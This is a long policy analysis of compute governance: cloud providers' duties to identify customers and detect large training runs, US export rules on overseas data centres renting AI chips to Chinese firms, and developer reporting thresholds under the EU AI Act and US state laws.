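Billing records give the number of chips and the time. To turn them into an amount of computation, the provider also needs the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, the fraction of that speed they achieve on average:

operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit rate. If a customer rents 30,000 H100s for 100 days and gets 40 percent of their peak speed, the total is

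30,000 × (100 × 86,400) × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

The bill would list this as 72 million chip-hours. The result is just above 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

Heim and colleagues give a larger cluster for the same threshold, about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. At the 16-bit speed used here, those chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ in the same time.

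Small changes in the assumptions can decide whether a customer has to report. At 30 percent utilisation, the 30,000 chips would perform only 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations and stay below the threshold. If the customer trained in 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilisation, the total would double to 2.1 × 10²⁶. Billing records contain neither utilisation nor number format, but measurements from the chips can supply utilisation, which is why Heim and colleagues recommend using both kinds of record where possible.

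A customer's total is also only an upper limit on any single training run. Egan and Heim note that developers try many versions of a model, so a project may use two to four times as much compute as the final run. If the 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations covered a whole project, the final run may have taken only 2.6 to 5.2 × 10²⁵. A provider with only billing records can therefore rule out a large training run but can't prove that one took place.

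Egan and Heim propose warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. In the example, the customer would reach those levels after about 48 and 77 days and cross the threshold on day 97. That leaves the provider almost three weeks after the second warning to finish its checks. It would usually have longer, because customers negotiate with a sales team before renting 30,000 chips.

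Regulators need to revise the threshold regularly. At 40 percent utilisation, the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two days. But better training methods also produce more capable models with the same amount of compute, so a regulator that keeps raising the threshold could miss capable models trained with less.

### Recognising a training run

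A provider can look at the pattern of a customer's activity to judge whether the customer is training a model or serving its users. In 2024, a large training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between servers and little to or from the internet. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy from such measurements. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, so the accuracy could be lower in a commercial data centre.

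Even 95 percent accuracy may not be enough, because very large training runs are rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, 10 of them reportable, and its software misclassifies 5 percent of each group. It would flag 9 or 10 of the reportable jobs and about 50 others, so roughly five out of six reports would be mistaken. Heim and colleagues would therefore collect a declaration from the customer first and use the software to decide which declarations to question.

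Training has also become harder to recognise since 2024. Developers now put more compute into reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Much of this training consists of running the model, so it can look like ordinary use.

A customer can also try to avoid detection by moving between providers. If the customer in the example spent 33 days with each of three providers, taking the half-trained model along each time, each provider would count only about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to trigger the 50 percent warning. To address this, Heim and colleagues propose recording the rate of computation as well as the total, since each provider would see a cluster capable of crossing the threshold within 97 days.

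Providers could also compare customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance or a legal exemption. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their common customers without revealing the others.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a version of these duties in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft regulation covered American companies that provide "infrastructure as a service", meaning they rent out basic computing on which customers run their own software. It combined Donald Trump's presidential order of 19 January 2021, which was about foreign hackers who rent American servers, with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI.

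The identification duty came from Trump's order and had no compute threshold. A provider would have had to collect a name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses from every prospective customer. It would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. The duty would have covered free trials and services that only speed up the delivery of web pages.

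Providers would also have been responsible for their foreign resellers. If a provider had evidence that a reseller was not identifying its customers, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

The narrower AI duty would have required a provider to report when a foreign customer used its service to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and disclosed that the training run existed. The department left the exact technical threshold to later rules. It defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not have escaped the duty by deliberately staying ignorant.

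The proposal would also have let the Secretary of Commerce order providers to refuse or restrict accounts linked to a foreign person or country with a record of malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues point out that this power would not have covered a foreign customer with no such record who was training a model that might be dangerous later. The AI reporting duty would not have applied to American customers.

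The department estimated that the rule would cost companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate assumes 25 providers and no American resellers. The high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although the department thought most of them did not resell cloud computing. The cost per company varies much less, from about $11,000 to $93,000.

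The department also estimated that a provider would need 20 minutes to report a training run. That may be enough time to fill in a form once the provider knows about the run, but not to work out whether a customer's 72 million chip-hours were used to train one model or many.

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from an automated page that follows federal regulations, FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which had matched no final rule to the proposal as of February 2026. Trump revoked Biden's order, the original basis for the AI reporting duty, when he returned to office in January 2025. The identification duty is based on Trump's own earlier order, so his administration could still revive it.

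### How concentrated the relevant market is

The case for regulating cloud providers relies partly on their small number. The Commerce Department described the market as "dominated by four large providers", and Heim and colleagues expected that far fewer companies could host frontier AI than there are banks. Akimitsu's Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,410 for cloud infrastructure seems consistent with a market of a few large companies and many smaller ones.

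But that index measures revenue from all cloud services, not AI capacity, and it leaves out the chips that cloud companies keep for their own products. Amazon has the highest cloud revenue, but Google owned twice as much AI compute as Amazon at the end of 2025. A regulator that used revenue to decide which company to inspect first would wrongly start with Amazon.

Epoch AI's ownership estimates can be used to calculate roughly how much AI compute is for rent. Meta has no cloud business in these estimates, so subtracting its 2.25 million H100-equivalents from the world total of 20 million leaves 17.75 million. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would together have 68 percent of this rentable total if Google rented out its entire fleet, and 59 percent if it rented out only a quarter. Both figures assume that every other owner rents out all its compute, which is certainly wrong for some of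 them. Still, a duty on the four largest cloud companies would probably miss about a third of what a customer could rent.

Many more than four providers could host a reportable training run. About 8,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in a year at 40 percent utilisation. The owners outside the seven largest together hold over 4 million H100-equivalents, enough in principle for about 500 fleets of that size. The real number is probably much lower, because some of those owners have larger fleets and many have smaller ones.

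A cluster of 8,000 H100s needs roughly 10 megawatts. Egan and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had at least that capacity in 2023. American technology companies owned most of them, and only a minority contained AI chips.

Concentration is therefore a weak argument for choosing cloud providers to report on very large training runs. Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of frontier developers, and there may be just as many providers able to host a run of 10²⁶ operations. Concentration is a stronger argument when the aim is to find barred customers, because they won't report themselves and a government can list the cloud providers without knowing in advance who those customers are.

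A duty to check customers is also hard to apply to companies that use their own chips. Both papers would define "compute provider" broadly enough to include in-house use, so Meta could not avoid the duty by saying that it has no customers. The government would then have a record of Meta's compute but no independent check, because the same company would be declaring the work and verifying it. A milder form of this problem arises when a provider owns part of the developer it is supposed to check.

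### Data-centre landlords

A colocation company, which leases data-centre space to tenants who install their own equipment, knows how much electricity each tenant uses. But if the tenant is a cloud company, the landlord may never learn who rents the tenant's chips.

The landlord can roughly guess the size of a tenant's cluster from its power draw. A tenant whose servers draw 37 megawatts could be running about 30,000 H100s. The same power would run fewer chips of a more powerful type, but those chips would do more computation in total, so the landlord can't estimate training compute without knowing which chips the tenant has installed.

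The 2024 proposal probably would not have covered colocation companies, because it applied to services in which the customer typically does not control the underlying hardware, and colocation tenants usually own their servers. A front company could have bought servers and installed them in rented data center space without dealing with any company required to identify it.

A light reporting duty could narrow this gap. If landlords reported each large tenant's name and contracted power, officials could look for tenants that had not registered as cloud providers. They could also ask landlords whether a company's chips are where it says they are. A check of this kind cast doubt on Nvidia's list in the Megaspeed case.

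### Objections to the duty on cloud providers

Many objections to the Commerce Department's plan date from 2021, when the department requested comments on an early version that did not yet require reports on AI training, and received 21. More criticism followed the full proposal. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, supported the goal but said the plan's deficiencies would make it ineffective. The i2Coalition, an association of mostly small and medium-sized companies, including cloud providers and web hosts, submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024).

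These proposals raise privacy concerns because providers would hold more personal data, which governments could ask for. Customers also rent computing on the understanding that the provider won't inspect their work. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a small number of companies running very large jobs, that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals much more than companies, and that providers already hold the billing records. This is a good defence of a scheme with a high threshold, but not of the 2024 proposal, which would have collected details from every customer, including Americans, partly to find out which ones were foreign.

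Confidential computing may eventually reduce the conflict. Some recent chips can run a customer's work in a sealed area and produce cryptographic proof of selected facts about it. A developer might prove how much compute a run had used without showing the provider its code. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested these methods in commercial use, and the same technology can hide information that a provider could otherwise check.

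Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, which raises the concern that similar duties would be expensive for cloud providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already make similar checks. A better answer to the concern is that the cost depends on how many customers a company has to check. Egan and Heim's threshold would apply to customers who spend tens of millions of dollars, and a few days of investigation would add little to the cost of a contract that size. Under the 2024 proposal, a small web host with thousands of foreign customers would have had a much heavier burden relative to its revenue.

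The department considered exempting small companies but rejected the idea because hackers could use the exempt ones. That reasoning is sound for cyberattacks, which may need only one server. For large training runs, a threshold based on capacity would exempt most small companies without creating the same loophole, because a provider with a few hundred chips can't host such a run.

**False identities.** Some of the 2021 comments warned that skilled hackers would get past any identity check. Shell companies create the same risk for AI compute. Egan and Heim reply that so few customers need enormous clusters that officials could investigate some of them directly, and that providers could ask where a customer's money comes from. These measures would make deception harder for a company that wants 30,000 chips, but they would offer little protection against one that rents 500 chips under each of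 several names. That may be enough chips to run a finished model.

Commenters in 2021 also expected foreign customers to switch to providers based outside the United States. The department's draft would have made this easier because it did not count American cloud companies' foreign subsidiaries as American providers. A customer might have avoided the checks by signing a contract with its American provider's foreign subsidiary.

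Egan and Heim accept that a purely American scheme would drive some customers away over time. They propose common standards among allied governments, overseen by a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. Its members apply extra checks to business from countries that don't follow the rules. Such an agreement would take years, and a customer could avoid being reported by using a provider in any country with enough chips and no reporting requirement.

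Their other answer is to use foreign data centres' dependence on American chips. The United States could withhold exports from countries or companies that refuse to identify their customers.

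## Licences for overseas data centres that depend on who uses the chips

The United States has twice tried to use chip export controls to decide who may access large amounts of compute abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 relied on approving a few large data-centre operators. The Trump administration never enforced it and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The interim final rule that replaced it, in force since 19 November 2026, depends on who rents the chips. If a data centre outside the United States gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s, the companies that supply and run it need a licence.

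### A few approved operators

The Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted buyers the government trusted. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. Buyers in 18 allied countries could receive unlimited quantities, unless their headquarters or ultimate parent was in an embargoed country. Officials would normally refuse applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million total processing performance (TPP), equal to about 50,000 H100s. A country could at most double its allocation by making security commitments to the US government.

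A customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Suppliers still had to notify the government before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s), as JD Supra notes.

For large operators, the Diffusion Rule built on a scheme for approving data centres in advance, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had created a few months earlier. The rule split the scheme into two kinds of status. Companies from the United States or certain allied countries could apply to become "universal" validated end users, which allowed them to build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries with a single approval. Companies from most other places could apply for "national"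 status, which allowed them to build in specified locations up to a specified size.

An operator with universal status had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and it could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. Because these limits were percentages, the largest companies gained the most from approval. Google could have placed 350,000 of its 5 million H100-equivalents in Malaysia if all of them had counted. The five hyperscalers together could have placed about 1 million there, 20 times the default allocation for the whole country. An operator with 20,000 H100s could have placed only 1,400, fewer than the small-order exemption allowed a customer to buy in a year.

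The scheme relied on AI compute being concentrated among a few large buyers. By vetting five American companies, the government could have covered about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and it could have required reports and security measures as conditions of approval. Each company would also have risked losing a valuable status if it broke the terms.

This approach made sense if the aim was to influence where most AI compute goes. It offered much less protection against a barred customer who needed only a small part of the total. Ten front companies could have bought 17,000 H100s a year under the small-order exemption, at 1,700 each, as long as nobody discovered that they had the same owner. Approving an operator also did not determine which customers it would accept. How well operators would have screened customers is unknown, because nobody enforced the rule.

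### What needs a licence since November 2026

Since October 2023, US rules had required a licence to export advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. Many companies took this to mean that a Chinese company could not buy the chips but could still rent them, and a company that could rent chips openly had less reason to smuggle them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result of this reading, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as data centres there offered computing power to Chinese customers.

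The Commerce Department closed part of this gap earlier in 2026. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the department said it would enforce licence requirements for chips going to Chinese companies' operations outside China. But the department's guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence to send AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from a listed country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau. A Singaporean subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

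Law firms' summaries differ on whose access counts towards the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the combined access of all such companies at a data centre. Katten describes a limit for each company and advises operators to keep a running total for each customer group. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s, the data centre is over the limit on WilmerHale's description and well under it on Katten's.

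Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. The limit applies to the total across "linked data centres", which are separate sites, connected physically or digitally, that share resources and workloads as a single pool. Three linked sites that each rent 300 H100s to the same Chinese company therefore provide 900, which is over the limit.

Unlinked sites are a more serious gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated operators and have 14,000 without pushing any of them over the limit. It would struggle to train one large model on chips this scattered, and if it connected the sites, officials might treat them as linked. But it could run many copies of a finished model without connecting the sites.

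According to Holland & Knight, the licence requirement also applies when a data centre's customer is from an unlisted country but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The data centre therefore has to know who its customer's models are for, which billing records do not show.

The requirement can also apply after chips are delivered. If a data centre then starts to provide the restricted access, the rule treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, and whoever possesses the chips needs a licence for it. WilmerHale point out that this includes an operator that had no part in importing them. American companies' foreign data centres are not exempt.

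The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company refused access to chips in Malaysia could therefore try to rent the same kind in Virginia. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, which was not finalised, would have required the American provider to identify that customer.

### Checks on the customer's customers

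The exporter usually does not know who will rent the chips it ships, so the rule requires it to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give that information to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The checks must establish whether companies or people from a listed country directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers.

If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the exporter must presume that the restricted use is taking place, and needs a licence unless it can resolve the doubt. Without this presumption, an exporter would be safest asking nothing. The presumption also affects operators acting in good faith. A landlord may not know who rents its tenants' servers, and local privacy law may prevent a cloud company from naming its customers.

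The US government is using a small number of chip sellers to reach a much larger number of data-centre operators. An operator that wants next year's chips has to satisfy the company that supplies them, even if American officials have no authority to enter its building. But the exporter, which may be a server assembler with a small compliance staff, has to rely on what the operator tells it, and a false customer list is harder to detect than a missing one.

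Other companies may end up doing some of the checking. Katten advise banks that finance data centres to consider export controls when deciding whether to lend, and to write them into loan agreements. They also advise operators to reserve the right to audit customers and cut them off. Many existing contracts may not include that right, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

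Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those without one risk losing access to future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer consider it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. One reason is that the transition applies to data centres providing "significant" computing power, which WilmerHale say the rule does not specifically define.

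Officials will decide applications case by case, whereas they start with a presumption of denial for direct sales of most advanced chips to Chinese companies. The government can therefore allow some rentals with conditions, making possible the partial access that Egan and Heim preferred to a complete ban.

The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. A system that generates text, images or code does not qualify. The supplier must tell the bureau who the customer is, how much compute it gets and what checks the supplier made. Katten found the exception inconsistent with the rule's introduction, which allows data centres serving recommender systems to continue for only 90 days without a licence.

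### How many operators could cross the limit

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out at

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Newer equipment reaches it with far fewer units, as figures from National Law Review show.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
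| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 758 is about 0.004 percent of that. At the server prices Epoch AI has collected, 758 H100-equivalents would cost between $27 million and $38 million, and the servers would draw just under 1 megawatt before cooling. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so a site could be well below that threshold and still be large enough to need a licence now.

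The limit is also far below what a developer needs to train a leading model. At 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s perform slightly less than 10²⁵ operations in a year, about a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The chips are much more useful for running models. Sastry and colleagues roughly estimate that each copy of a finished model needs a few dozen chips, so the same cluster could run about 20 copies.

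Concentration measures are of little use at this scale. Suppose 1,000 operators had 758 H100s each. Together they would own 3.8 percent of the world's AI compute but add only about 0.01 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of ownership, which an antitrust analyst could ignore. Yet each operator could supply a Chinese customer with the most compute allowed without a licence, and would need a licence if it added one more server.

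Ownership figures can't show how many such operators there are. Subtracting the chips of the seven largest owners and the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies own leaves about 3.3 million, enough for more than 4,000 fleets of 758 H100s. The actual number of operators is certainly much lower, and some have all their chips in the United States, where the rule does not apply. But if a regulator supervised only the five hyperscalers, a barred customer could still turn to many other operators.

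A higher limit would reduce the number of operators to watch, but it would also let each of them rent more to Chinese companies without a licence. The Diffusion Rule's exemption was more than twice as large, although the two figures are not strictly comparable. The old one limited what a customer could buy in a year, while the new one limits the computing power a data centre provides to certain users. If the new limit stays fixed, it will also shrink relative to the world's stock of AI compute. If that stock keeps doubling every nine months, 12 million TPP will be less than 0.001 percent of it by mid-2027.

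### Whether the government has the authority

American export law traditionally covers goods, software and technology that move from one place or company to another. When a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays where it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

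WilmerHale doubt that the bureau has the legal authority for every part of the new rule. Besides the earlier advice, they point to the bureau's support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote use. If the bureau already had this power, it is hard to see why it wanted Congress to grant it.

The bill has passed the House but not the Senate. Its sponsor, Republican congressman Michael Lawler, told colleagues that controls on physical exports do not apply to remote access, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. A company challenging the rule could quote both him and the bureau's own advice, though neither would bind a court.

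The government says the law already covered much of this. In its view, chips were exported "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them, directly or indirectly, or was the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data centre's computing power. The bureau says the requirement has meant this since 2023, and it encourages companies that broke it to report themselves. Katten recommend that they talk to a lawyer first. A company that relied on the earlier advice would, by reporting itself, expose itself to a penalty under an interpretation that no court has tested.

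The old and new requirements cover different data centres. If one Chinese company rents 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s, only the old requirement applies, because the company is the main user but the site is below the new limit. If it rents 40,000 of 100,000, it is no longer the main user, but the new requirement applies because the site has more than 50 times the new limit. Nvidia's own policy would not have ruled out the larger site. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

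The government's legal case seems strongest when an exporter is about to ship chips, because a licence that depends on what the buyer will do with them is a familiar kind of export control. The case is weaker when a foreign operator that bought its chips lawfully accepts a new customer, because the operator is providing only computing time. If a court struck down only the licence requirement for new customers, the government could still refuse the operator more chips. That may be enough to make the operator comply, because chips age quickly and need replacing.

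The rule also divided the agencies that have to apply it. The bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen with one of the bureau's rules. WilmerHale take the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. The bureau still has to process the licences, so its willingness to enforce the rule matters as much as how the rule is drafted.

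### Five new licence countries and the monthly reports

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to use them for. The government considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Officials will judge each application partly on how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with the bureau.

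Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the government receives monthly reports on the shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) places the reporting duty on the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips, and WilmerHale and National Law Review agree, though some summaries place it on the American recipient. Each report is due by the first business day of the following month and lists the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

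The exemption revives part of the Diffusion Rule's approach, since it spares the hyperscalers most of the delay while smaller local companies wait for licences. The limit on Chinese customers still applies to American operators. Microsoft could receive chips in Malaysia without a licence for the country, but it would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s there to a Chinese company.

Licence applications cover non-American buyers and monthly reports cover American ones, so the bureau should be able to combine them to count nearly all lawful shipments of controlled chips to the five countries. Neither source covers chips that arrived before November 2026.

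### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Host governments can require information that American officials can't easily get. A few days before the November rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 are operating. A government can register all 55 sites without working out which operators are the largest, and its inspectors have legal access to the buildings.

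Malaysia also has an incentive to require disclosure. Stan reports that the United States may impose import restrictions or new licence rules on countries that tolerate evasion. China's foreign ministry has called the American rule economic coercion and promised to protect Chinese interests. A disclosure law gives Malaysia its own information about the industry, which it would need in a dispute with either government.

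Import figures would be the more useful part of the disclosure. Malaysian officials could compare them with the sales that exporters report to Washington, if the two governments shared their records. Malaysian import data has already revealed the large deliveries to Megaspeed. But import figures alone don't show how many chips are still at a site.

Power use can't fill that gap. Take a data centre that draws 50 megawatts, and assume that an H100 with its share of the server needs 1.25 kilowatts. If cooling and other overheads add 20 percent to the servers' power use and every server is for AI, the site could contain about 33,000 H100s. If overheads add 50 percent and half the remaining power goes to ordinary servers, it could contain about 13,000. The difference of 20,000 is 26 times the American limit for Chinese customers, even though the example assumes that officials know the type of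 chip. Chips that sit idle for part of the day would widen the range further.

Power readings can still help detect false declarations. If an operator declares 30,000 busy H100s at a site that draws only 10 megawatts, the declaration must be false, and the chips may be somewhere else. The readings would not reveal the removal of 758 chips, because that would change the site's consumption by less than 3 percent.

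Malaysia's trade ministry also lacks data on the data centres' customers, and disclosures of imports and power use would not provide it. Officials could know that a site has 10,000 H100s and still be unable to tell whether Chinese companies rent 500 of them or 5,000. Only the second number would exceed the American limit, and the operator's customer records contain the evidence for it.

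## Reporting by the owners and users of the largest clusters

The duties on foundries, chip sellers and cloud providers all require one company to find out about another. A government can instead require the companies that own or use the most compute to report on themselves. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required this of a small group of companies until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union and three American states have since placed duties on developers of very large AI models, but none of these laws requires a company to report its clusters.

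### Two reports under the 2023 order

President Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) set separate reporting duties for model developers and cluster owners. It required reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. These companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights and how the weights were protected, and hand over the results of safety tests. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.) Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

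The order set thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. They covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mostly biological sequences. They also covered clusters whose machines were in a single data centre, had network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

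With both reports, officials could check a developer's claims against a cluster owner's. If OpenAI declared a training run and Microsoft declared a cluster, officials could work out whether the cluster was big enough for the run. But the order did not require owners to name a cluster's users, so officials would still have had to ask which cluster each run used.

### The cluster threshold in H100s

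An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI, so the threshold works out at

10²⁰ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100s

The order did not specify a number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 runs at half that speed, so the threshold would be about 101,000 chips instead of about 50,000. The lower figure seems the better reading, because the order set the threshold by theoretical maximum speed. But chipmakers also advertise a speed twice as high for calculations that can skip zeros, a technique called sparsity, and at that speed about 25,000 H100s would reach the threshold. A company with 40,000 H100s could therefore have argued in good faith that it did not have to report.

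By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the servers and networking, so a cluster at the threshold would draw about 73 megawatts before cooling. Nvidia's later GB200 is 2.5 times as fast and needs about 2,090 watts, so about 20,000 of them would reach the threshold while drawing only 42 megawatts.

At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster at the threshold would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A developer willing to wait a year could complete the same run on 8,000 H100s. That is less than a sixth of a reportable cluster, so only the developer's report would have revealed the run.

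### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The department first collected this information through a mandatory survey sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent system. The draft in the Federal Register (2024) kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it specified that speed be measured without sparsity, raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second, and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre.

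Companies would have reported every quarter on their current activities and their plans for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have had to include any large training run planned before 15 October. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions about the model, its security and its safety tests. No supplier could give such early warning, because only the developer knows what it intends to train. But a company that decided on a run in late April could have finished it on a large cluster before the next notice was due on 15 July.

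The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if 15 companies had to report. Its proposal for cloud providers earlier the same year could have covered far more companies.

The estimate included zero because 10²⁶ operations was more than all or virtually all models then in use had needed. The department was building the system before many models crossed the threshold, so it had time to test the forms on a few companies, but the first reports might contain very little.

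The duty to report would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone located in the United States. A Chinese developer training a model in China would not have had to report. The draft included American companies' foreign branches but did not mention foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies under local law.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the reporting rule.

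### What developers have to report now

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission if training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. The developer must do so within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses a systemic risk, though the developer can argue otherwise. The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. It covers any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies.

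The EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the American one, so more developers can afford to reach it. On H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's central estimate for what Anthropic paid in 2024 is $1.95 per chip-hour. At that price, a run at the EU threshold costs about $14 million, and one at the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about $135 million.

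California was the first American state to pass a law of this kind, SB 53. The law, included in AGORA's public collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model on release and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

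Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a law firm's overview, reports that the law uses the same two thresholds and is likely to affect companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, also uses these thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and says they in effect set a national standard, because developers release their models in all three states.

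| Law | Training compute above | Revenue above | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | No threshold | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million, for the heavier duties | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

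California's law covers developers based on how much compute they use, but does not require them to report that amount. Developers must publish facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the size of the training run or the location of the cluster. Biden's order would have given officials both of those facts, in some cases months before the model existed.

Because the threshold is based on revenue, a start-up with no products but a billion dollars from investors could pay for several runs of 10²⁶ operations without having to publish a safety framework in California. The affiliate rule prevents a large company from avoiding the requirement by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with little revenue of its own.

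### The largest owners and the largest users

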